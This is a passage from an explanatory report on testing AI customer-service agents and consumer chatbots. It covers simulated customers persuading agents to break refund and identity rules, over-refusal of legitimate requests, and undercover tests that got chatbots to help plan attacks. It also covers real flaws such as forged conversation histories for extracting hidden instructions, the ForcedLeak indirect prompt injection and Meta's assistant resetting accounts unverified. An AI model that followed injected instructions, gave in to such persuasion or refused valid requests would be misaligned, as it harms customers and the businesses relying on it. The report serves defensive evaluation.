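| Commands to override the agent's instructions | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Insistent repetition | 47.5% | 65.0% |
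| Forbidden request with no strategy | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| "DAN", a well-known role-play jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |

The last column reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It is easy to confuse with pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

The 42.5 percent figure for customers with no strategy is perhaps the most worrying for a business, because these customers asked for something forbidden and kept talking. CRAFT's planning raised that figure by 27.5 points. General-purpose jailbreaks added little, and one of them, DAN, did worse than asking normally. A red-team test that used only well-known jailbreaks would have underestimated the risk.

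Removing only the deception planner cut the success rate from 70 to about 47 percent, and removing only the policy analyser cut it to 55 percent. Removing the avoidance adviser alone cut it just to 67.5 percent, a difference of two conversations in 80. This result gives little support for using a separate component to manage strategic silence, which Nakash and colleagues call important for avoiding detection.

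The shop's identity rule was much harder to break. CRAFT got past GPT-4o in 2.5 percent of attempts, and the customer with no strategy never did. Against Qwen2.5 70B, the weakest agent, CRAFT succeeded in 31.7 percent of attempts. The paper's text gives higher figures, 6.7 percent for GPT-4o and 46.7 percent for Qwen, but these are the chances of at least one success in four attempts. The gap between the two domains may exist because the identity rule requires one definite step, while many airline rules require the agent to judge whether a customer's story makes them eligible.

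The researchers also tested three defences that changed only the agent's instructions. Telling the agent that the policy outranks the customer's messages did not make it put the policy first consistently. Repeating the whole policy before every reply helped somewhat, and repeating only the rules relevant to the request helped more. Even with the best defence, at least one of four CRAFT attacks succeeded in more than 80 percent of scenarios, averaged over five models.

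### Newer models under pressure

GPT-4o is now an old model, and CRAFT's customer had read the whole policy, which few real customers could do. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against a customer who knew neither the policy nor the agent's tools and had to learn the limits from the agent's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol played this customer in a simulated shop, with a plausible story and a series of persuasion tactics, switching to another when one failed.

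The table gives the share of conversations in which each agent failed. In the last column, the customer had first completed an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation.

| Agent | No set strategy | Story and tactics | After a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
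| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8% | 47.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.9% | 48.4% | 63.7% |

These rates also count failures other than rule-breaking. If the agent keeps refusing, the customer eventually gives up and asks for something the policy allows, and an agent that doesn't complete this request also fails. The rates therefore overstate how often customers obtained something forbidden, and they can't be compared directly with CRAFT's. The 153 attacks behind the middle column cover only 17 scenarios, each in nine versions with different names and order details.

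Making a legitimate request first raised the failure rate by an average of 17 points, even though that request gave the customer no right to the second. Longer conversations alone don't seem to explain this. In the two models the researchers checked, ordinary attacks spread over a similar number of turns didn't produce the same increase. The researchers suggest that the agent becomes more trusting after a successful exchange. Sending GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash the full policy again just before the attack did not help, and their combined failure rate remained at about 51 percent. CRAFT's reminders, which came before every reply, worked slightly better, but they were tested on older models.

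Pressure from customers can also make agents fail without breaking a rule. In *XYEval* (2026), customers who kept insisting on a bad solution lowered agents' scores in most domains, and angry customers could get an agent to transfer them to staff when this would not help. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulated complaints and similarly found that agents sometimes gave too much to aggressive customers and often failed to take the initiative with passive ones. A passive customer with a valid claim may therefore get a worse result than an aggressive customer whose claim is not valid.

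Someone has to read the conversations to tell whether an agent was persuaded or made an ordinary error. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) proposes a rubric for this. The reviewer first identifies the explicit rule, then checks whether the agent broke it after the customer pushed for an exception. An agent that cancels the wrong order by mistake would not count as persuaded.

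### Refusing the wrong customers

Some researchers also count wrongful refusals, so that an assistant can't score well by refusing every request. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), another test of agents, calls a refusal justified if the policy, a missing approval or a hazard warrants it. Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate and safe request without such a reason.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues pair every attack with at least one similar request that the policy allows. In one attack, for example, a customer seeks a refund to an unapproved destination, while in the matched request a customer asks for a refund to a gift card already on the account. For each attack, the agent earns credit only if it explicitly refuses the forbidden request and handles the rest of the conversation safely. The researchers multiply this credit by the share of matched requests that the agent completed, then average over all the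 attacks. An agent that refuses 90 percent of forbidden refunds but completes only half of the valid ones would score about 45 percent, and one that refuses every request would score zero.

An agent that completes 90 percent of valid refunds but refuses only half of the forbidden ones would also score about 45 percent. The retailer would lose money on the forbidden refunds this agent grants, whereas the other agent would drive customers away. The retailer should look at both rates and decide which kind of error costs it more.

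The same study tested two defences that check the agent's proposed actions before they take effect. One is a program with fixed rules drawn from the policy, and the other is a second language model that reads the whole conversation. The model reviewer reduced failures by 9.4 points on average, compared with 8.4 for the fixed rules. But the fixed rules raised the combined score by 8.6 points, and the model reviewer raised it by only 2.0. With Claude Opus 4.8, the model reviewer increased correct refusals from 71 to 75 percent while the combined score fell from 66 to 64 percent, so the agent must have completed fewer legitimate requests. The average failure rate was still about 30 percent with either defence.

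*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also found that fixed checks need not obstruct honest customers. It placed such checks around agents in the airline and shop of τ²-bench. The checks blocked at least one tool call in 199 of 1,968 conversations, and in 80 percent of those 199 the agent still completed the task. No customer in that benchmark tries to trick the agents, yet they attempted something the policy forbids in about one conversation in ten. Missing verification or consent was the most common reason for a block.

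Some refusals are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong because the policy is ambiguous. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested agents on ambiguous retail policies and found that, for every model, agents told to be direct denied the most requests and agents told to be very helpful denied the fewest. A business that changes its assistant's tone may therefore change who gets a refund, even if its refund policy stays the same.

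### What carries over to a live service

The weaknesses found in simulations probably carry over to real deployments better than the reported percentages do. An agent that accepts a false story in a simulated shop could accept the same story from a real customer, but whether the business loses money depends on much that the simulations leave out.

The most obvious omission from the simulations is staff. In the retailer's case, the policy requires the assistant to pass a $240 refund to an employee, so a test should count that transfer as a success. But Hashemi Rad and colleagues consider an agent untrustworthy if it transfers a customer it could have served within the rules. Each view makes sense for some requests, so a retailer has to specify which transfers are correct before testing. With no employee to take over, the simulations also cannot show whether a busy member of staff would catch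 the false story or approve the refund because the assistant's summary sounded reasonable.

Live services can also have fraud checks that a simulated shop lacks. The password-reset tool in TACT-Bench sends a link to whatever address the agent enters, provided the account exists, so only the agent's judgement protects the account. A real shop could restrict the tool to addresses already on file, and the same mistake would then do no harm. Checks on the tools are less useful when a customer lies about what happened, because a payment system can enforce a $100 limit but can't verify that a parcel arrived damaged.

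Keeping the policy secret offers some protection, since CRAFT was less successful without its policy analyser. But it isn't a strong defence, because the customers in TACT-Bench never saw the policy and still caused many failures. Shops also have to tell customers most of their return rules, and an agent reveals a little more each time it explains a refusal.

Most real customers would give up long before the simulated customer in TACT-Bench, who works through a series of tactics. But a determined fraudster can return with a new account and reuse what worked last time, whereas CRAFT did not learn from earlier conversations. Simulated attackers may also be less dishonest than real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes refused to play the dishonest customer, and the researchers had to discard those conversations.

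Honest customers are hard to imitate, even for a simulation that makes few serious errors. Shi and colleagues found that the simulated customer made serious errors in only 4 of 194 conversations, but they note that it lacks real people's slang, poor grammar and varied knowledge. Sierra reports success rates of about 85 percent for text agents that reason before answering, compared with 26 to 38 percent for voice agents on calls with realistic noise and interruptions. Identity checks were the main obstacle for voice agents, because an agent that misheard a name or email address could not verify the caller. A retailer that tests its assistant only in writing could miss many of the wrongful refusals on its phone line.

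## Undercover tests of consumer chatbots

Some testers attack the product that customers use instead of a simulated shop. They open ordinary accounts without telling the company and record the chatbot's responses. Recent tests of this kind have concerned violence and the safety of teenagers, but the testers encounter the same kinds of safeguards that a retailer depends on, including trained refusals, filters and account suspensions.

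### GAO's test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, released the results of its undercover tests on 18 November 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to provide information that could help someone plan an attack. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO normally reviews government bodies and tells them what to fix, but it made no recommendations here because the products are private, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

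GAO used survey and web traffic data to pick the four platforms, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains. After discussions with experts, it chose two scenarios: an attacker using explosives to kill or injure many people, and an attacker damaging the electrical grid to hurt the economy. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labeled the platforms A to D. In spring 2026, the investigators posed as ordinary users of the consumer versions, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

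The investigators triggered and bypassed safeguards on all four platforms, using techniques that GAO describes as common. They got usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO notes that the time needed depends on the topic and the user's experience.

Some safeguards took effect only after the investigators had obtained the information they sought. Both platforms in the grid scenario removed information they had already supplied, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO could not tell whether the removals were a safety measure or an error. In either case, an attacker could have copied the information before it was removed.

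GAO checked the chatbots' information through research, surveillance, site visits and interviews with experts. GAO director Kevin Walsh said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a bomb squad commander had confirmed the explosives information was technically sound. The investigators changed some checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. They called the plans "largely viable", which is a judgement about planning, not a prediction that an attack would succeed.

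The checks also showed that some maps were wrong, some plans overlooked physical barriers, and one proposed date did not match a scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two platforms in the explosives scenario were "free of hallucinations". But GAO's results list exact dates only for those two platforms, so the mistaken date probably came from one of them. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions.

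### Why GAO did not name the platforms

GAO published neither its prompts nor the names of the four platforms, which it identified only by letter, because it feared that publishing them would help others repeat the tests. An attacker who knew which platform had given the most useful answers would know which one to try first. Walsh said the agency had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish the research at all, but he thought that staying quiet would be like "putting your head in the sand".

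The report does not name the platforms, so parents and businesses cannot use it to choose a chatbot, but the names would not have helped them much. GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons among platforms. Platforms A and C faced different scenarios, so their results could differ because of the topic. Two platforms given the same scenario were tested only once each, so their results could differ because of luck or the investigators' skill that day.

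Random assignment stopped GAO from choosing the harder scenario for a particular company, but it did not solve this problem. There are only six ways to divide four platforms between two scenarios, and a single draw cannot even out the differences among so few products. To rank the platforms fairly, investigators would have to test each one several times in both scenarios. GAO was asking whether people could misuse these products, and one confirmed success on each was enough to show that they could.

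The secrecy also makes the findings harder to check. According to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), Anthropic said it could not verify them and asked GAO for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO could share that detail privately, and a developer could fix the flaw without anything being published. OpenAI had enough material to review hundreds of ChatGPT's responses, so GAO's secrecy did not fully extend to the companies.

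### The missing comparison with a web search

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It objected that GAO had no measure of "uplift", the advantage the model gives a user over working without it. If an ordinary web search would have produced the same information just as quickly, the chatbots added little danger. GAO agreed that a controlled test of this would have value, but replied that its investigation had not set out to measure how much time a chatbot saves.

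GAO acknowledges on the web page introducing its *Artificial Intelligence* that the information "wasn't new", but says the chatbots combined it into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". GAO timed its work with the chatbots but had no comparison group, so the weeks or months are only an estimate.

A researcher could measure uplift by giving the same planning task to two similar groups, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The uplift would be the difference between the groups in time and quality. Until someone does this for these products, GAO's report is weak evidence about how much the chatbots increase the risk of an attack.

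A harmful response in an undercover test is much stronger evidence that the safeguards failed than that the chatbot supplied information unavailable elsewhere. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, requires a refusal when the context indicates illicit intent, "even if the same information would be appropriate in another context". A response that breaks this rule is a safeguard failure whether or not a search engine offers the same facts.

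### What ChatGPT contributed

OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from information supplied by the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. The objection is fair for the phrase "viable plans", because MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. GAO referred OpenAI to its description of the methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. Experts could have settled much of this dispute by grading the unedited responses alone.

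OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three, or 0.9 percent, fell short of its policies. Similarly, Walsh said representatives of a company he did not name told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer alternatives. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, according to FedScoop. He added that the investigators still got the information they were after.

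Both accounts can be true, because a few harmful responses may be enough for an attacker, especially when combined with answers that are harmless on their own. If each request had an independent 0.9 percent chance of producing a faulty response, someone making 325 requests would have about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. If the developer made such responses ten times rarer, the chance would still be about one in four.

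OpenAI also sent the requests behind the 325 responses to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that Astra refused the requests that had led to the three faulty responses, and generally refused more often and offered more safe alternatives. GAO did not verify these results.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a replay is easier to withstand than a new test, in which GAO's investigators could have read Astra's first refusal and changed their approach. Jain and colleagues' AI attackers did much better when they could learn from their earlier attempts. The replay is some evidence of progress since the spring, but it doesn't show that the same investigators would fail against Astra.

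SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it moderates some accounts more strictly than others. GAO used paid accounts based in the United States, which the company considers lower risk than free or foreign ones. GAO's result for Grok may therefore not apply to a free account abroad, but someone planning an attack could also pay for a subscription.

### Ten chatbots and accounts for 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online hate, published a similar test with CNN in March 2026, but named the products. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys who were planning violent attacks, such as school shootings and assassinations. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika in November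 and December 2025.

The researchers collected 720 responses. According to AI CERTs, they tested ten platforms using nine scenarios, an American and an Irish persona, and two prompts per scenario. Engadget counts 18 scenarios because it counts each scenario once per persona. But the figures from AI CERTs give only 360 responses (9 × 2 × 2 × 10), so its description must leave something out.

Judging by the published percentages, the right total is probably 720, which gives each chatbot 72 responses. A total of 360 would give each one 36. AI CERTs reports that Claude refused 68 percent of requests, which fits 49 refusals out of 72. No whole number out of 36 rounds to 68 percent, since 24 gives 67 percent and 25 gives 69. Each chatbot therefore probably gave four scored responses in each of the 18 scenarios. The researchers may have sent each of the two prompts twice, or scored two more prompts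 that AI CERTs does not mention.

GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped the supposed attacker in more than half of their responses. The products differed widely.

| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% |
| ChatGPT | Assisted in 61% |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in most |
| Claude | Refused in 68% |

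The figures for Perplexity and Meta AI come from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, and the ChatGPT figure comes from Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*. ASIS International also reports that Claude discouraged the attacker in 76 percent of cases, and Engadget notes that no other chatbot did this reliably. However, about 23 of Claude's 72 responses were not refusals, though these did not necessarily contain useful help.

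### OpenAI's objection to the study

OpenAI objected that the study was flawed, and the objection is partly justified for the exact percentages. If ChatGPT's 72 responses were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval around its 61 percent would be about 50 to 72 percent. But the responses came from only 18 scenarios. In the worst case, the four responses in each scenario always agree, so the effective sample size is 18 and the interval is about 38 to 84 percent. The study therefore can't establish that ChatGPT would help such a user more often than not.

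All ten chatbots faced the same scenarios, which makes a comparison fairer than it would be in GAO's test. Perplexity helped every time, while Claude refused about two thirds of the time. Even with an effective sample of 18, chance alone is a poor explanation for that difference. The order of chatbots with closer scores is much less certain. A ranking by refusals also favours a product that refuses too readily, so parents would need to know how each chatbot handles a teenager's innocent questions about the same subjects.

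The results also depend on what the researchers counted as assistance. GMA News reports that they included advice on locations and weapons, and some of that information may be harmless in another conversation. Under OpenAI's own rule, whether a chatbot may provide it depends on the context. Even an ordinary fact could be forbidden help if the boy had already made his intention plain, but if he had not, a strict scorer might have counted a reasonable answer as a failure. Someone has to read the conversations to tell which case applies.

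Gizmodo fairly described the study's findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour, but still "eyebrow-raising at the very least". OpenAI has good grounds to dispute the 61 percent figure, but one transcript in which ChatGPT helps a user identified as 13 plan violence is enough to show that the safeguard can fail. To rebut that, OpenAI would have to show that the researchers misread the transcripts.

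### Parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens

Safeguards for teenagers can also include alerts to their parents. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than 4,000 prompts. The results led to a dispute over a three-hour delay before the alerts work.

Sending more prompts does little to settle that dispute. If a tester sets up an account and sends every worrying message within the first three hours, no alert will arrive, however many messages there are. The same messages might produce alerts the next day, so the first test alone does not show that the alerts never work.

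The delay would still leave a gap in protection, because a teenager may write to the chatbot about an urgent danger during those three hours. The most useful test would send the same messages before and after the delay ends and report the two results separately. Parents could then see how well the alerts work once active and how long a child goes without them.

### Errors without an attacker

All of these testers were looking for dangerous behaviour. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that works on the use of data, instead asked AI models 22,000 ordinary questions about public services and found errors in their answers.

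With 22,000 independent questions, a test can estimate an overall error rate with a 95 percent margin of error of at most about 0.7 percentage points. That rate can indicate how often ordinary users get a wrong answer, provided that the questions resemble the ones people ask and the testers have reliable answers to check against. The share of harmful responses in GAO's test does not indicate how often ordinary users would receive them, because the investigators chose each message to get round a safeguard.

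A thief might talk a retailer's assistant into an unapproved refund, and an honest customer might ask it about the deadline for returns and get the wrong date. The honest customer's question is far more common, and the retailer may have to honour the answer, as Air Canada did. A red-team test that looks only for unapproved refunds would miss wrong answers to ordinary questions.

### What an ordinary account reveals

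Unlike many invited testers, an undercover tester gets the finished product with all its safeguards working together. The company cannot prepare for the test, put the tester's account under special rules or demand redactions before publication. But undercover testers take some legal risk, because misleading a company about who they are may break its terms of use.

Undercover testers can also observe what a company does after a suspicious conversation. In GAO's tests, one company suspended an account and two removed parts of chat histories. These measures matter because a chatbot's refusal is not the only protection. Anthropic told GAO that it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated" and therefore uses several layers. GAO's tests triggered some layers of this kind, but on every platform the investigators got the information before the layers stopped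 them.

Outsiders see only part of these later layers. beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, which summarizes CCDH's study, cites the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT for possible violence, and the company banned the account but did not alert law enforcement. An undercover tester would have seen only the ban. An invited tester with access to company records could find out who reviewed the account and why they did not call the police. With similar access, GAO could have learned why the two chat histories lost some of their contents.

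The main weakness of undercover tests is the delay between testing and publication. CCDH's study took about three months to appear, and GAO's took at least five. All four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the tests. Google said GAO had tested earlier models, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the same of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026).

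This reply is usually true, because developers release new models every few months. Companies could therefore give the same reply to almost any careful investigation, including one that had found a flaw the new model still has. A new version may also have faults of its own, so the company's claim of improvement needs testing as much as its earlier claims of safety did.

Testers could repeat the most important part of their work on the current version shortly before they publish. GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November, and OpenAI had already run its replay on GPT-6 Astra when it wrote to the agency in October. Each original test had taken less than 12 hours, so GAO's investigators could have spent a few days in the weeks before the release attacking the newer versions, adapting to each refusal as they had in the spring.

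## Flaws found in companies' own customer-service assistants

GAO and CCDH tested chatbots that millions of people use. Outsiders publish far less about the assistants that businesses put on their own websites and support lines, and they usually describe one flaw at one company. A team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, instead measured how common certain flaws are across thousands of sites.

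### Chatbot plug-ins on 10,000 websites

Many small businesses get a chatbot by installing a plug-in, ready-made software that connects a website to a commercial model such as GPT. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plug-ins in *When AI Meets the Web*. They searched an August 2024 archive of the public web for traces of the plug-ins' code and found it on 10,417 websites. They left out enterprise platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they considered less prone to the flaws they were studying, so their figures apply mainly to the cheaper end of the market.

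They then installed each plug-in on a test site of their own and inspected the messages it sent. A language model keeps no record of a conversation, so the plug-in has to supply the earlier messages each time the visitor writes. Eight of the plug-ins took this history from the visitor's browser without checking that it was genuine. A visitor could therefore insert invented messages and, with seven of the eight, pass them off as instructions from the site's owner. Developers train models to put the owner's instructions above the visitor's, but that protects the owner only if the plug-in labels each message correctly, which these seven did not ensure.

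The eight plug-ins were on about 8,000 websites, roughly three quarters of the sample, but not all of those sites had a working chatbot. When the researchers visited 200 random sites from the whole sample, a chatbot answered on 125. Some of the others had run out of credit with OpenAI. If chatbots worked on the same share of the 8,000 sites, someone could attack the chatbots on about 5,000 of them.

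Kaya and colleagues tried to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions on 300 randomly chosen live sites that used the most popular plug-in. Asking directly worked on 1 percent of the sites, and each of two kinds of forged message worked on just over half. Altogether they extracted instructions from 219 chatbots, or 73 percent. They had no copies of the real instructions, so they judged success by reading the replies, and a few of the extracted texts may be hallucinations. Most of the leaks did little harm in themselves, because about three quarters of the extracted texts were minor variations on standard templates.

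Outsiders can also use a company's chatbot for unrelated tasks at the company's expense. Brejlová describes this misuse of simple customer chatbots in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*. Kaya and colleagues tested it by asking for computer code from simulated assistants for a water-bottle seller, which ran on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the owner's instructions ruled out unrelated tasks, ordinary messages never succeeded. Messages forged to look like the owner's instructions succeeded in 31 of 50 runs on OpenAI's models.

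Stricter instructions protected tools much less. The researchers gave the assistant a tool for notifying staff, then tried to make it send a malicious link to the whole company. Ordinary messages succeeded in about 37 percent of runs, however strict the owner's general instructions were. Three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku sent the link every time, and the other seven models almost never did. Adding explicit rules to the tool's own instructions cut successful attacks by 40 to 75 percent. The retailer would therefore have to protect its refund tool separately, because telling the assistant to stick to its job might not be enough.

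All of these models are now old, and few of the live sites had tools that an attacker could target. About 7,600 sites used the most popular plug-in, but in April 2025, two months after the plug-in introduced tools, the researchers found tools switched on in only 144 chatbots.

Customer reviews are another way for outsiders to get text into a chatbot, because fifteen of the plug-ins collect text from the website to help answer questions and don't separate the shop's own words from its customers'. Kaya and colleagues took 100 random shopping sites with working chatbots and, on the 36 that displayed reviews, asked the chatbots about them. Thirteen repeated details from the reviews. With a sample of 100, the true share of such sites whose chatbots do this could plausibly be from 7 to 21 percent.

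An attacker could hide instructions in a review on such a site and affect later customers, whereas a forged history affects only the forger's own conversation. For ethical reasons, the researchers planted nothing on real sites, so the 13 percent measures exposure to the attack, not its success. The figure may be too low, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and several refused to discuss customers.

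In October 2024 the researchers told the makers of all eight plug-ins about the forged histories. Four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plug-in had moved the message history to its own servers. Another maker left the flaw in place, saying that some customers' setups depended on editing messages, and added a warning to its logs. The other six had not fixed the flaw when the paper appeared. The one full fix covered about half of the affected sites, but use of the other seven plug-ins grew from about 3,800 sites in August 2024 to about 5,700 in April 2025. The paper's tables number the plug-ins instead of naming them, so a shop can't easily tell whether its own is among them.

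### Eurostar's website chatbot

*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes at length from a report by Pen Test Partners, a British security firm that tested Eurostar's chatbot without a commission from the train operator. A filter screened each message, but the server checked only whether the latest one had passed. Ross Donald, who ran the test, could therefore alter earlier messages and get the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and the name of its model. He could also make it display web code of his choosing in the chat window.

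The limits on confidentiality and content failed, mostly because the software around the model accepted what the browser sent without checking it and displayed the model's output without sanitizing it. Testing the same model through the developer's API would have missed these faults.

Donald obtained no other customer's data. Eurostar's spokesperson said in City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that customer data sat behind a login. The two sides agree on this point, so it is probably right. The article's headline overstates the findings. Donald saw a possible worse attack, in which one visitor's code would appear in another visitor's chat, but he did not test it.

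Eurostar handled the report badly. Pen Test Partners wrote to the address in Eurostar's published disclosure policy on 11 June 2025 and again a week later, but received no reply. After almost a month, Pen Test Partners contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn, who told it to use the disclosure programme, which it had already done. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced the programme and could find no record of the report.

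SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports the researchers' claim that a Eurostar executive suggested their persistence could look like blackmail. They say they made no threat. Such an accusation could deter other researchers, especially those with no promise of legal protection.

Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the original email. It also told City AM that it had promptly addressed any issues found in early testing, which is hard to believe because it had lost the report for weeks. The date of the fixes is not public. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, so the fixes took at most about six months, but Donald wrote that he did not know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

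### Hidden instructions in Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce, a Salesforce platform included in the AI Agent Index, lets businesses build agents that work with their customer records. Noma Security reported a flaw in it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaw affected businesses that used Agentforce with a web form for sales enquiries. An attacker could submit an enquiry containing hidden instructions (an indirect prompt injection) that could make the agent send confidential customer records to the attacker.

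Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains that the agent followed the injected instructions only later, when an employee used it for routine work. Testing the agent by chatting with it as a customer would therefore have missed the flaw. An employee reading the agent's answers might have missed it too.

Salesforce's AgentForce failed to protect private data for three reasons: the model treated a stranger's text as instructions, the agent had permission to read the records, and Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses included an expired one that an attacker could buy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce regained control of the expired address and restricted its agents to addresses on the list. A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a site for Salesforce users,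 that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

These changes close the route data could leave by, but they do not stop the model from following hidden instructions, a problem that Kaya and colleagues say has no generally accepted solution. Someone might still get an agent to do harm inside the company, for example by altering a record it has permission to change.

Salesforce had the restriction in place by 8 September, six weeks after the report, and Noma published its findings on 25 September, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*. The flaw's severity score of 9.4 out of 10 reflects how much damage an attack could do and how easily, not how many businesses had the vulnerable setup or whether anyone had attacked them.

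### Meta's account support

In the clearest case from 2026, attackers used a flaw before the public knew about it. Meta introduced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March, and attackers found that it would help them take over other people's accounts. Sims reports in *Hackers tricked Meta's AI chatbot into handing over Instagram accounts, including Obama's* that chat logs found by the news site 404 Media show attackers doing this from the launch. They mainly wanted short or common usernames, which resell for high prices.

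This was mainly a failure to limit what the assistant was permitted to do. Meta had let the assistant reset accounts, and the assistant did so without asking for any identity verification, according to TechRadar's *Meta patches flaw*. A model that was harder to persuade might have refused more of the requests, but a firm identity check in the reset system would have blocked them whatever the model did. Password resets in Hashemi Rad and colleagues' simulated shop had the same weakness.

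People who had been watching the attackers' channels made the flaw public. Researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure instead, reporting a flaw privately and publishing after the vendor has had time to fix it. Meta told 404 Media that it had closed the loophole, and Sims notes that messages among the attackers support this. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, described the problem on 1 June, so attackers may have been able to use it for almost three months.

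The number of stolen accounts is less certain. Someone else began posting messages from Barack Obama's account at about the same time, but Sims writes only that the same method might have been used. Jane Manchun Wong, a former Meta employee, claimed that it had worked on her account and those of other well-known users.

### Other published cases

The table gives four more cases, with details from Nearshore Americas, Mitchell's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (2025), Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) and an advisory from the security company Tenable.

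| Assistant | What researchers found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lenovo's support chatbot | Attackers could have gained access to support chats without a password | Lenovo fixed the flaw and said there was no evidence of stolen customer data |
| A customer-service agent built on Microsoft's Copilot Studio | The agent gave out complete customer records | Microsoft patched the problem |
| Google's platform for building chatbots | Someone who had taken over one chatbot could monitor its conversations and sometimes interfere with others | Google patched it in June 2026, about seven months after its discovery |
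| Yuma AI's chatbot for online shops | Anyone could retrieve other customers' orders and shipping addresses without logging in | The advisory lists no known solution |

Yuma's case is the closest to the hypothetical retailer's. Several online shops use the same chatbot, so each could have inherited the flaw from its supplier without making any mistake. The flaw let a stranger see a customer's order, so a shop that tested only its refund limit would have missed it. To find it, the shop would have needed to ask the chatbot for another customer's order.

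Lenovo's case again involved the software around the model. The chatbot did not check what visitors typed or what it sent back to the browser. Donald said the fixes Eurostar's chatbot needed were "not exotic", and the same seems true of Lenovo's. Conventional web security testing could have found many of the flaws in both, though it would not have shown whether either model could resist manipulation.

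### A wrong promise to an honest customer

Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer during ordinary use, without being attacked. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked it about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent months trying to get a partial refund. An airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree.

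In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

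This did not make the airline automatically liable for every mistake. Rivers decided the case under the law of negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to establish five things:

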